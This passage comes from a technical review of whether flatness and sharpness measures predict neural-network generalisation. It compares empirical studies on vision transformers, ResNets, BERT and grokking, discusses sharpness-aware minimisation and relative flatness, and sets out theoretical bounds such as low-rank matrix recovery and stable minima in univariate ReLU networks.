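3. They added batch normalisation. With large batches the top eigenvalue didn't fall, but test accuracy improved at high learning rates.
4. They trained with SAM. A larger radius lowered the top eigenvalue at both batch sizes, but it improved test accuracy only with small batches.

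The stability limit helps explain the learning-rate results. With large batches, the top eigenvalue ends up near 2/η, so it mostly reflects the learning rate η rather than what the network has learned. Raising the batch size in step with the learning rate keeps the training noise about the same, and accuracy seems to depend mainly on that noise.

This is good evidence against using the top eigenvalue as a general predictor, because all of these networks came from ordinary training, with no weights rescaled by hand. But the study covers one family of networks on one dataset, and Kaur and colleagues warn that the Hessian's trace might behave differently. The study also leaves open whether measures unaffected by rescaling do better.

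### Vision transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness measures in 2023, mostly on transformers, which earlier comparisons had left out. They used adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbation of each weight by the weight's size, and computed it with and without logit normalisation, which corrects for a classifier's confidence.

The first collection consisted of 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay, dropout and learning rates. Their test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, a wide enough spread that a good predictor should be able to rank them. The second consisted of similar transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, and the third consisted of the 72 versions of CLIP. The table gives tau between sharpness and test error at the middle of three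 radii. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Models and test images | Worst case, normalised | Worst case, not normalised | Average case, normalised | Average case, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on ImageNet, ordinary images | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Transformers pretrained on more images, ordinary images | −0.48 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
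| CLIP, ordinary images | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.06 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 | −0.06 | −0.50 |

If sharpness and test error were unrelated, tau for 56 models would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The 0.08 in the first row is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but the −0.42 next to it is clear evidence that flatter networks did worse by that measure.

The 0.44 correlation is a real exception. It barely changed across the three radii, and the correlation was also positive on five other sets of test images. But the same measure gave −0.12 for the transformers pretrained on more images, so its success on the first collection did not carry over to the second. Across the two collections combined, the pretrained models generalised much better, yet their sharpness was similar or higher.

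In the first collection, worst-case sharpness with logit normalisation split the transformers into two clear clusters, those trained with dropout and randomly skipped layers and those trained without. The clusters didn't differ much in test error. Within each cluster, stronger weight decay fairly consistently lowered the error on altered images, but sharpness didn't reflect this improvement.

These transformers had not fitted their training data exactly, so the slope of the loss could have distorted the worst-case measures. To rule this out, the researchers trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among the remaining transformers, tau between sharpness and test error was negative for all 48 combinations of measure and radius they tried, ranging from −0.04 to −0.68.

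Sharpness ranked the ResNets slightly better, though not with the theoretically preferred measures. Ordinary sharpness, which rescaling can change arbitrarily, had a tau between 0.14 and 0.30. Adaptive sharpness without logit normalisation had a negative tau in 14 of 16 cases. Its invariance to rescaling removes a mathematical objection to ordinary sharpness, but did not improve the ranking here.

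The most consistent pattern was that higher learning rates went with lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. Flatter networks were therefore better where high learning rates helped, as they often do for a ResNet trained from scratch, and worse where high learning rates hurt, as they did for CLIP on unusual images.

### Pairing sharpness with size

Cheng and colleagues published the strongest reply in June 2026. They argue that earlier studies lost information by combining sharpness and network size in one formula. Their alternative, the Pareto contradiction rate, avoids such a formula. Among pairs of networks in which one is lower in both sharpness and size, it measures how often that network has the larger generalisation gap.

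Here is an example with four invented networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Size | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.35 |

The method makes no prediction for two of the six pairs, AB and BC, because A and C are both flatter than B but larger. In the other four pairs (AC, AD, BD and CD), the first network is lower on both measures and should have the smaller gap. That prediction fails only for CD, where the gap is 0.40 for C and 0.35 for D. The error rate is therefore 25%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

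Sharpness alone gets two of the six pairs wrong (BC and CD), a rate of 33%, and size alone also gets two wrong (AB and CD). Combining them lowers the rate only because it excludes AB and BC, the pairs on which they disagree. So a low Pareto contradiction rate means that the two measures are reliable when they agree, not that they can order every pair.

Cheng and colleagues trained 590 networks in twelve settings, each with its own dataset, architecture and optimiser, and kept the 455 with a training loss of at most 0.01. They combined four measures of sharpness with four of size. Two of the size measures were the length of the weight vector and the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

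The radius of the nudges made the biggest difference. At the large radius, each weight gets a random nudge with a standard deviation of half its own size, enough to flip the sign of about one weight in 44. The table shows how often each method got the order wrong in eight of the settings. The small-radius columns use the trace of the adaptive Hessian, which is the limit for very small nudges.

| Network | Small-radius sharpness alone | Large-radius sharpness alone | Small radius and weight size | Large radius and weight size | Large radius and output size |
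|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 13.4% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 17.5% | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 39.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
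| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 39.4% | 32.0% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 12.8% |

On its own, small-radius sharpness was worse than guessing in six of the eight settings. For the first vision transformer, the flatter network had the larger generalisation gap in 84.8% of pairs. Large-radius sharpness did better in every setting. This may partly explain why the 2019 scores looked good, since weight changes that cause up to 10% training error reach well beyond the minimum.

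The radius mattered much more than whether the researchers summarised the curvature by its trace or its top eigenvalue. For VGG13 without batch normalisation, paired with weight size, the trace gave 61.0% contradictions and the top eigenvalue 59.0%, while their large-radius versions gave 3.0% and 5.6%. The measures that worked in these experiments therefore differ considerably from the textbook picture of a flat minimum, which is about curvature at the minimum itself.

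Large-radius trace sharpness with output size stayed below 13% in eleven of the twelve settings, including all six where the researchers trained with the AdamW optimiser. One of the sixteen combinations could look good in a given setting by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain good results in eleven.

WideResNet without batch normalisation is the exception, with contradiction rates from 27.7% to 61.8% across the sixteen combinations. Output size alone got 29.1% of all pairs wrong, so adding sharpness barely helped. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether better measures would fix this or some other factor is missing.

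### Does the choice of models explain the difference?

The studies of 2023 and 2026 both include ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measure the average rise in loss when each weight gets random noise proportional to its size. In 2023, with noise of 0.4 times the weight's size, the tau with test error was −0.31. In 2026, with noise of 0.5 times the weight's size, ranking by sharpness alone put 13.3% of pairs in the wrong order, which corresponds to a tau of 0.73. The small difference in noise is unlikely to explain why the results differ.

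The collections of networks differ more. In 2023 the researchers varied the learning rate, the augmentation, the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation and the use of mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images. In 2026 they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next). Andriushchenko and colleagues had pointed out that those four hyperparameters all largely reflect the amount of noise in training. If more noise leads to both flatter minima and smaller generalisation gaps, sharpness will rank such networks well by their gaps, even if flatness itself does nothing to improve generalisation.

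The 2023 results support this explanation, because the strong correlation among ResNets broke down only when the researchers pooled networks trained with different augmentation. Cheng and colleagues did not vary augmentation. It can make a network both sharper and more accurate, as Mason-Williams and colleagues found with ResNet-18.

But the choice of models can't be the full explanation. Small-radius sharpness did badly on the same networks that large-radius sharpness ranked well, so the collection wasn't easy for every measure. All sixteen combinations failed on the WideResNets without batch normalisation, even though those networks varied in the same four hyperparameters. Vision transformers also count against the explanation, since in 2023 they showed no strong positive correlation even among networks with the same augmentation.

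The studies also measured generalisation differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared sharpness mainly with test error, which depends only on the predicted labels. Cheng and colleagues used the gap in cross-entropy, which also reflects overconfidence.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models were compared, and some of the rest from which target was predicted. A good test would apply the 2026 measures to networks trained with different augmentation and check how well they predict test error. For now, large-radius sharpness is a reasonable guide for comparing runs that differ only in settings such as learning rate and batch size, but a poor one for choosing between training recipes.

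### Language models

The evidence on language models is thinner. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied copies of BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. Other researchers had fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Only the random seed differed between runs, which changed the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

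The copies did about equally well on ordinary MNLI test pairs but differed on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", though both use the same words. On one part of HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

The researchers measured sharpness for 50 of the copies. Worst-case sharpness had a tau between −0.11 and 0.05 with the error on ordinary test pairs. These values are weak evidence either way, because the copies' errors were so similar that their order was mostly noise. Errors varied widely on the part of HANS that tests for shared words. There, tau was between −0.09 and −0.24 for worst-case sharpness and between −0.16 and −0.58 for average-case sharpness, so the flatter copies tended to do worse. On another part of HANS, the average-case correlations were weakly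 positive, so sharpness did not consistently predict which copies had learned a shortcut.

HANS is also a hard test of sharpness as a predictor of generalisation, because its sentences come from a different source than the training pairs. The usual theoretical arguments for flat minima assume that training and test data come from the same source.

Unlike the networks in these experiments, a large language model on its first pass through the pretraining text is far from fitting every example, so its weights are not at a minimum and worst-case sharpness at a small radius mostly measures the slope of the loss. The loss on each fresh batch already estimates the loss on new text from the same source, so sharpness adds little at that stage. Sharpness could matter more when the model sees the same text many times, because training loss then keeps falling after held-out loss starts to rise. A useful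 comparison would rank such runs by large-radius sharpness and by held-out loss, across different model sizes and numbers of passes through the data.

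## What happens when training is pushed towards flat solutions

Changing flatness during training and measuring whether test accuracy also changes is a direct way to test whether flatness causes good generalisation. Researchers have pushed training towards both flat and sharp solutions. The usual method for pushing it towards flat ones is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

### One step of SAM

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, set out to minimise the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Searching for that point at every step would be far too slow, so SAM approximates it. For small ρ the loss is close to a straight slope, and the worst nudge of length ρ points along the gradient. Each training step then has four parts:

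1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch, at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρg/‖g‖, the approximate worst point nearby.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch again at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary step with the new gradient.

The toy network with weights a and b fits its one example exactly whenever ab = 1. If training starts at (2, 0.51), just off the exact fit at (2, 0.5), with a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves to a nearby exact fit and stops. SAM with ρ = 0.1 takes its gradient from further up the slope, at about (2.02, 0.61), so its step is more than ten times as large and overshoots to (1.97, 0.42). The next step overshoots the other way, to (1.996, 0.564). The change in a is proportional to b, so a falls by 0.028 on the side where b is large and rises by only 0.024 on the side where b is small. As SAM keeps overshooting,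 the network drifts along the curve of exact fits towards the flattest one, (1, 1).

### How much SAM helps

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) trained two image classifiers on ImageNet with and without SAM. They tuned the settings for the runs without SAM, then reused them for the runs with SAM. Muon, an optimiser now common in training large language models, evens out the size of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. The table gives validation accuracy averaged over three runs.

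| Network | Optimiser | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | AdamW | 74.26% | 79.17% |
| Vision transformer | Muon | 74.95% | 79.97% |
| ResNet-50 | Stochastic gradient descent | 77.35% | 77.99% |
| ResNet-50 | Muon | 77.05% | 77.84% |

The gain is about five points for the transformer and less than one for the ResNet. SAM computes two gradients per step, and these runs had the same number of epochs, so the SAM runs took about twice as much computation. The 2020 experiments accounted for this by running ordinary training for twice as many epochs and keeping the better result. SAM still gave lower test error, for example 1.6% instead of 2.2% for one wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

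In 2020, SAM had its biggest effects on training sets with wrong labels. When Foret and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, a small ResNet reached 68.8% test accuracy with stochastic gradient descent and 93.4% with SAM. With 80% replaced, it reached 26.2% and 77.9%. So SAM can make a network much less likely to memorise wrong labels, at least on images.

### Why the gains do not single out flatness

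SAM finds flatter solutions by some measures. In a wide ResNet without batch normalisation, it lowered the top eigenvalue of the Hessian from about 24 to 1.0. But SAM also changes several other things, so this result doesn't show that flatness produced the gains.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) nudges the weights towards higher loss before computing each update. When several processors share a batch, each one computes its own nudge from m examples. Foret and colleagues found that smaller values of m tended to give better test accuracy. However, the bound that motivated SAM concerns the sharpness of the loss on the whole training set. If low sharpness of that loss were the cause of the better accuracy, a nudge computed from the whole training set should work at least as well as separate nudges computed from a few examples each.

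Another is the length of the gradient. Zhong and colleagues write the loss that SAM targets as

L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + smaller terms

where ∇L is the gradient. To first order, then, SAM penalises steep slopes and not curvature. This matters whenever training stops short of an exact fit, as it did for the vision transformers, which got only about 91% of their training images right with SAM. Mohnish Harwani's *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* cites earlier theoretical work that reached a similar conclusion, and another analysis in which SAM steers diagonal linear networks towards a small sum of absolute weights. That preference helps when only a few inputs matter, whatever the curvature.

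SAM also changes the features a network learns. On CIFAR-100, Zhong and colleagues found that a large SAM radius lowered the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of independent directions the network uses to represent its inputs. Lower-rank features could improve test accuracy even if flatness had no effect.

Two further results are hard to explain if the gains come from reducing sharpness. Foret and colleagues leave out the part of their objective's exact gradient that accounts for how the worst nudge moves as the weights change. Including it follows the sharpness objective more faithfully, but it made the results worse in their initial experiment. Zhong and colleagues tried a different shape of nudge, which limits the largest stretch a weight matrix can undergo. It took the vision transformer to 80.23% with Muon, the best result, but only to 78.71% with AdamW, below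 ordinary SAM, so the value of this kind of flatness depended on the optimiser.

Flatness and accuracy also did not always go together in experiments with SAM by Kaur and colleagues, Mason-Williams and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues. SAM does improve accuracy, but this is weak evidence that flatness causes generalisation.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalises, which makes cause and effect easier to separate. The standard task is addition modulo a prime such as 97. The network adds two numbers below 97 and subtracts 97 if the total is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Researchers train a small transformer on some of the possible pairs and test it on the rest.

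The transformer soon gets every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stays low. If training continues with weight decay, sometimes for hundreds of thousands more steps, that accuracy suddenly climbs to nearly 100%. The training loss doesn't predict this jump because it was already close to zero when the network was only memorising.

According to the research that Harwani summarises, the network eventually learns to represent numbers as waves, which lets it add any pair in the same way. This method needs smaller weights than storing each answer separately, so weight decay favours it. A different explanation, the flatness hypothesis, is that the network generalises when it reaches a flat region.

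### Rewarding sharpness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, followed relative flatness through a million steps of grokking. The measure, which is lower for flatter solutions, stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply at about the time that generalisation began. Han and colleagues point out that this timing could have a common cause, so they also intervened. They subtracted a multiple λ of the measure from the training loss, which rewards the network for being sharp. For one example, the version they used is

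‖W‖² · (1 − Σp²) · ‖φ‖²

where W holds the last layer's weights, φ is the list of features that feeds into it, and the p are the predicted probabilities. This is the approximation that Opazo criticises. To keep training stable, they scaled φ to length 1, capped the size of W, and softened the probabilities in the formula.

The table compares ordinary training with training under the sharpness reward. SST-5 is a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, and TinyBERT and DistilGPT2 are small pretrained language models. The last column gives the highest value the measure can take, calculated from the cap and the number of classes.

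| Network and data | Validation accuracy, ordinary | Validation accuracy, rewarded for sharpness | Relative flatness, rewarded | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% | over 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% | over 600 | 720 |

All the networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy. When the researchers removed the reward partway through training, validation accuracy rose to the usual level, which looks like grokking on real data. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, though in places they write "potentially necessary".

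The last two columns suggest that the lower accuracy could come from the networks' uncertainty and not from sharpness as such. The measure can get that close to its maximum only if the softened probabilities are spread almost evenly over the classes. For the ResNet, the reward lowered the loss by about 22 units, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The reward therefore trained the networks to be as unsure as possible while still putting the right label slightly ahead.

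The recovery is also hard to interpret. When Han and colleagues removed the reward from the ResNet, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began lowering it on a schedule, and added weight decay. Any of these changes could have helped the network generalise.

Results from their milder settings suggest that flatness is not strictly necessary for generalisation. With λ cut to a tenth, the ResNet stayed sharp by their measure, but its validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a tighter cap on the last layer, it stayed sharper than an ordinary network and reached about 75%. The experiments therefore show only that a strong push towards sharpness hurts accuracy, consistently across random seeds.

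### Flat networks that still memorise

Harwani ran the opposite test in 2026, pushing training towards flatness in transformers with one or two layers. The networks learned addition modulo 97 or 113 from 30% of the pairs. The four conditions were no regularisation, weight decay, SAM, and SAM with weight decay. Each condition had five random seeds, and SAM was run at nine radii. A run counted as generalising once its accuracy on both the training and validation pairs passed 99%.

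None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, and neither did any of the 20 runs without regularisation. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. Yet SAM alone produced by far the flattest networks. In one-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113, the top eigenvalue averaged 0.00003 with SAM alone at a radius of 0.5, 0.002 without regularisation and 0.055 with weight decay.

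So low sharpness was neither sufficient nor necessary for these networks to generalise. With weight decay and a SAM radius of 1.25, the same kind of network reached nearly perfect validation accuracy even though its top eigenvalue averaged 66.

Without weight decay, the scores can keep growing, so some of the flatness under SAM alone may only reflect more confident predictions. The memorising networks' validation accuracies also call for some caution. They ranged from 26% to 45%, although guessing would give about 1%, and many were close to 30%, which is what a pure lookup table would score if the validation set included the training pairs.

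SAM did speed up generalisation when combined with weight decay. The table shows the SAM radius that gave the largest speed-up in each setting. The last column halves the speed-up because each SAM step computes two gradients.

| Task and network | Epochs to generalise, weight decay | Epochs to generalise, weight decay and SAM | Speed-up in epochs | Speed-up in gradients computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
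| Modulo 97, one layer | 11,169 | 2,798 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Modulo 113, one layer | 5,538 | 1,639 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Modulo 113, two layers | 11,266 | 5,616 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Modulo 97, two layers | 6,770 | 4,255 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The fourfold speed-up is therefore the best case. With two layers, SAM saved epochs but no computation, and the runs varied a lot. For instance, the two-layer network modulo 113 took 11,266 epochs, with a standard deviation of 9,705. Harwani measured the speed-up in epochs because the aim was to understand flatness rather than to reduce computation.

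The faster networks were not always flatter at the end of training. For one-layer networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the fastest SAM setting finished with a top eigenvalue of 1.27, about 23 times that of weight decay alone. If flatness speeds up the transition, it must do so before the end of training.

Harwani saw similar speed-ups on image and text data, but some of the thresholds for success were low. On IMDb film reviews, which have two possible labels, a network counted as generalising at 54% accuracy, although guessing gives 50%.

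### Why SAM might leave a memorising solution sooner

Harwani explains the speed-up with the equal-trace networks of Wen and colleagues, a lookup table and a network that has learned the rule. At each step, gradient descent multiplies a displacement in a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh, so an exact fit is stable if ηh is below 2. SAM first moves uphill and uses the steeper gradient there, which changes the multiplier to

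1 − ηh(1 + γh)

where γ is ρ divided by the length of the gradient, which Harwani treats as a constant. An exact fit is now stable only if ηh(1 + γh) is below 2, which is a stricter condition. If the curvature lies between the two limits, gradient descent stays at the solution and SAM leaves it.

Harwani's loss is half the squared error, so its curvatures are half those given earlier. In the flattest version of the lookup table with eight coordinates and 64 training examples, every nonzero curvature is 0.094. Weight decay favours smaller weights, and rescaling the neurons to minimise the sum of squared weights raises the curvature to 1.06, because the output weights grow as the others shrink.

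With η = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, both methods are stable at the flattest version. At the version with the smallest weights, each step multiplies a displacement by −0.60 under gradient descent and by −1.44 under SAM. After ten steps, a displacement of 0.01 has shrunk to about 0.00006 under gradient descent and, by this approximation, grown to about 0.4 under SAM. Weight decay therefore brings the memorising network to a point where SAM is unstable.

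The argument explains why SAM leaves the lookup table, but not why training then reaches the rule. In this example, the four-neuron network that computes the rule has a larger top eigenvalue than a lookup table whose neurons take the same value, so if SAM can't stay at that lookup table, it can't stay at the matching four-neuron network either. Harwani says training settles on the rule because of weight decay, and that the same stability limits may not hold for transformers trained with cross-entropy.

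### The dispute over relative flatness

Han and colleagues argue that the usual objections to flatness apply to measures that change when the layers are rescaled, and that relative flatness does not change. Harwani replies that relative flatness still depends on the network's confidence, and the formula supports this. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases raises that probability to 0.9986 and leaves every predicted label the same. The factor ‖W‖² becomes four times as large, but 1 − Σp² falls from 0.189 to 0.0027, so by this measure the network is about 17 times flatter.

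Han and colleagues study neural collapse, a state in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink to a single point. They prove that scaling up the last layer of a network in this state can make its relative flatness as low as we like, where lower values mean a flatter solution. The scaling doesn't change the features, so the network becomes flatter without learning anything new.

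Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, defend relative flatness and extend it to convolutional image classifiers. They report a strong positive correlation between their measure and the generalisation gap. But the trace of the Hessian in their exact formula also approaches zero as the network becomes certain of its predictions. The measure may still correlate with the gap among similarly trained networks, but it may not be reliable for comparing networks trained with and without weight decay.

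Harwani measured relative flatness in one-layer networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Networks trained with SAM alone at a radius of 0.75 memorised, and their relative flatness averaged 0.26. Those trained with weight decay and a SAM radius of 1 generalised, and theirs averaged 741. Han and colleagues consider relative flatness necessary for generalisation, but by this measure the networks that generalised were thousands of times sharper than those that memorised.

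These results show that low relative flatness is not sufficient for good generalisation, and they are strong evidence that it is not necessary across training methods. They do not show whether flatness helps when confidence is held fixed, because neither set of experiments controlled for confidence. Repeating both with normalised scores would be a much better test.

### When ordinary training seeks sharpness

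Han and colleagues also note that rewarding flatness improves generalisation much less than rewarding sharpness harms it. They take this as support for the old view that stochastic gradient descent already prefers flat minima. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) use a model simple enough to solve exactly to show that this preference depends on the data.

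Their network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in a row, with no ReLUs in between. The labels are the correct linear answers plus random noise. Infinitely many weight settings reach the lowest training loss, some of them arbitrarily sharp. With a small learning rate, earlier theory says that stochastic gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising

training loss + (η/4) · (average squared length of the batch gradient)

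At the lowest loss, the gradient over all the data is zero, but label noise keeps the gradients of single batches nonzero. Stochastic gradient descent therefore drifts towards the solution where the batch gradients are smallest.

That solution need not be the flattest. The trace of the Hessian sums each output's sensitivity to the weights, counting all outputs equally. The size of the batch gradients depends on the same sensitivities, but outputs with noisier labels count for more. The two measures agree if all outputs are equally noisy. If one output is much noisier than another, training can reduce the batch gradients by making the less noisy output more sensitive, which makes the solution sharper.

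A network with two matrices, two inputs and two outputs shows how large the effect can be. Each output should copy one input, and the noise on output 1 has a standard deviation of 1. The table follows from the formulas of Xu and colleagues.

| Standard deviation of the noise on output 2 | Trace that stochastic gradient descent selects | Lowest possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
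| 100 | 145.7 | 8 |

In the middle row, the path to the quiet output has a weight of 0.38 in the first matrix and 2.67 in the second. Each hidden unit connects to both outputs, so a large signal in the quiet path would create large gradients at the noisy output. Training keeps that signal small and makes up for it with a large second weight, which raises the curvature.

Every solution in this table computes the same function, so all of them have the same test loss. Among these solutions, sharpness does not predict generalisation, and choosing a flatter one does not change it.

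Xu and colleagues also found that more uneven label noise gave sharper solutions in small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched the linear network from small batches to the full training set, the sharpening stopped, which links it to batch noise. They suggest that uneven noise may contribute to the sharpening of language models, since words such as "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns and verbs. Their theory covers only small learning rates, and they expect very large ones might suppress the drift towards sharp solutions.

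## What has to be assumed for flatness to bound test error

No theorem can show that flat solutions always do well on new data, because the lookup table of Wen and colleagues fits its training set with the lowest possible trace and is wrong on every other input. Researchers have proved that flatness bounds test error under extra assumptions about the data, the network or the training method, and others have proved that some such assumption is necessary.

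### Filling in a low-rank matrix

The strongest guarantee is for recovering a low-rank matrix from far fewer measurements than it has entries, a problem much simpler than image classification. A matrix, or table of numbers, has low rank if all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, write the matrix as a product LRᵀ of two weight matrices and fit the measurements by squared error. L and R may have many more columns than the rank requires, so most exact fits give the wrong matrix.

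Take a 2 × 2 table in which three entries are known to be 1 and the bottom-right entry is missing. If the rank is 1, the rows are proportional, so the missing entry is also 1. When L and R have two columns each, the model can fit the known entries and put any number x in the last place. At an exact fit, the trace of the Hessian is

2 · (2‖L₁‖² + ‖L₂‖² + 2‖R₁‖² + ‖R₂‖²)

where L₁ and L₂ are the rows of L, R₁ and R₂ are the rows of R, and each row counts once for every known entry it affects. The lowest trace is 12 for x = 1, about 13.9 for x = 0, and 28 for x = 5. The flattest solution therefore has x = 1, which is correct if the table has rank 1. If the missing entry is really 0, the table has rank 2 and the flattest solution is wrong.

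The same thing happens in larger tables. The lowest trace at which a model can produce a given table is proportional to a weighted sum of the table's singular values, which are the sizes of its independent components, and keeping that sum small tends to give a table of low rank.

The main theorem assumes that each measurement is a weighted sum of all the table's entries, with random, normally distributed coefficients. If the number of measurements is at least a constant times r(d₁ + d₂), where r is the rank and the table has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, then with high probability every flattest solution recovers the table exactly. A 1,000 × 1,000 table of rank 5 has a million entries, but r(d₁ + d₂) is only 10,000. Ding and colleagues also prove exact recovery for one-hidden-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs, because learning such a network amounts to recovering a low-rank matrix.

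The proof needs measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank table. Observing individual entries doesn't do this, since a table whose only nonzero entry is hidden looks like a table of zeros. When only individual entries are observed, Ding and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, and their theorem requires a much larger share of the entries than the best-known method does. Their experiments suggest that recovery is still exact, so the weaker theorem may reflect the limits of the proof.

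### Labels that stay the same nearby

In 2021, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, introduced the measure that Han and colleagues later used in their grokking experiments. They split a network into a part that computes a list of features φ and a layer with weights w that multiplies those features. Since

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ

for any matrix A, changing the features by Aφ has the same effect on the output as changing the weights by wA. A flat solution therefore tolerates small changes to the features of its training examples, provided that the correct labels don't change as well.

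Relative flatness is defined as

κ = Σ (wₛ · wₜ) · tr(Hₛₜ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons s and t in the layer, wₛ holds the weights into neuron s, and Hₛₜ is the part of the Hessian that involves the weights of s and t. For the second weight of the toy network, κ is b² · 2a², which is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so rescaling the layers doesn't affect it.

Petzka and colleagues imagine a small cloud of points around each training example in feature space. The generalisation gap then has two parts. One measures how badly the clouds represent the real distribution of data, and the other measures how much the loss rises inside them. If the network is at a local minimum and the label is constant within each cloud, the rise is about δ²κ/(2m), where δ is the relative size of the clouds and m is the number of features. With N training examples and probability at least 1 − Δ, the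 full bound is approximately

gap ≤ N^(−2/(4+m)) · (κ/(2m) + C₁ + C₂/√Δ)

where C₁ and C₂ depend on how the features are distributed. Even a perfectly flat solution (κ = 0) has a positive bound because of these two terms. The bound also shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes 128 times as much data with 10 features, and about 5 × 10^77 times as much with 512, the number in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. Petzka and colleagues expect real datasets to be much more representative than this worst case.

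The theorem also assumes that labels have no noise and that two inputs with the same features have the same label. The lookup table breaks the second assumption. None of its neurons fires on an unseen input, so all 192 unseen inputs in the earlier example have all-zero features, but some have the label +1 and others −1.

Petzka and colleagues tested the assumption about constant labels on artificial data with four clusters, two per class. When the clusters were far apart, relative flatness correlated strongly with the gap. As the clusters moved closer together, the correlation weakened and eventually disappeared. In 110 small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated with the gap more strongly than the ordinary trace or the size of the weights did. Those classifiers differed in learning rate, batch size, optimiser and starting weights, so differences in training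 noise may explain part of the correlation.

### One input and a large learning rate

Gradient descent can settle only where the top eigenvalue is at most 2/η. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove what this implies for a network with one hidden layer and a single number as input. The output of such a network is a line with kinks. If the loss is half the squared error and every input lies between −X and X, with X at least 1, then

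Σ |change in slope| · g(position) ≤ λmax/2 − ½ + X · √(2 · training loss)

where the sum runs over the kinks and g is a weight that depends on the training inputs. To calculate g at a point, take the inputs to its right. Square their share of the data, then multiply by their average distance from the point and by √(1 + their average²). Do the same for the inputs to the left, and use the smaller result.

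For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9. With η = 0.5 and an exact fit, the right-hand side of the bound is at most 1.5. The slope can then change by at most about 11 at the centre but by up to about 8,700 at 0.9. A flat solution therefore has to be fairly smooth in the middle of the data, but not near the edges.

The guarantee holds only in the interior of the input range, such as the middle two-thirds if the inputs are evenly spread. There, however many neurons the network has, the gap between training and population loss shrinks with the number of training examples N at least as fast as N^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the solution also fits the training data in that region at least as well as the true function does, its squared distance from the true function shrinks as N^(−4/5), which is essentially the best possible rate for functions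 of this kind.

The inequality also explains why noisy labels are hard to memorise in this setting. Qiao and colleagues show that when the inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise, the top eigenvalue at an exact fit is at least of order N². Gradient descent cannot stop there unless its learning rate is of order 1/N² or smaller.

The choice of loss matters too, because confident networks look flat under logistic loss, whatever labels they have fitted.

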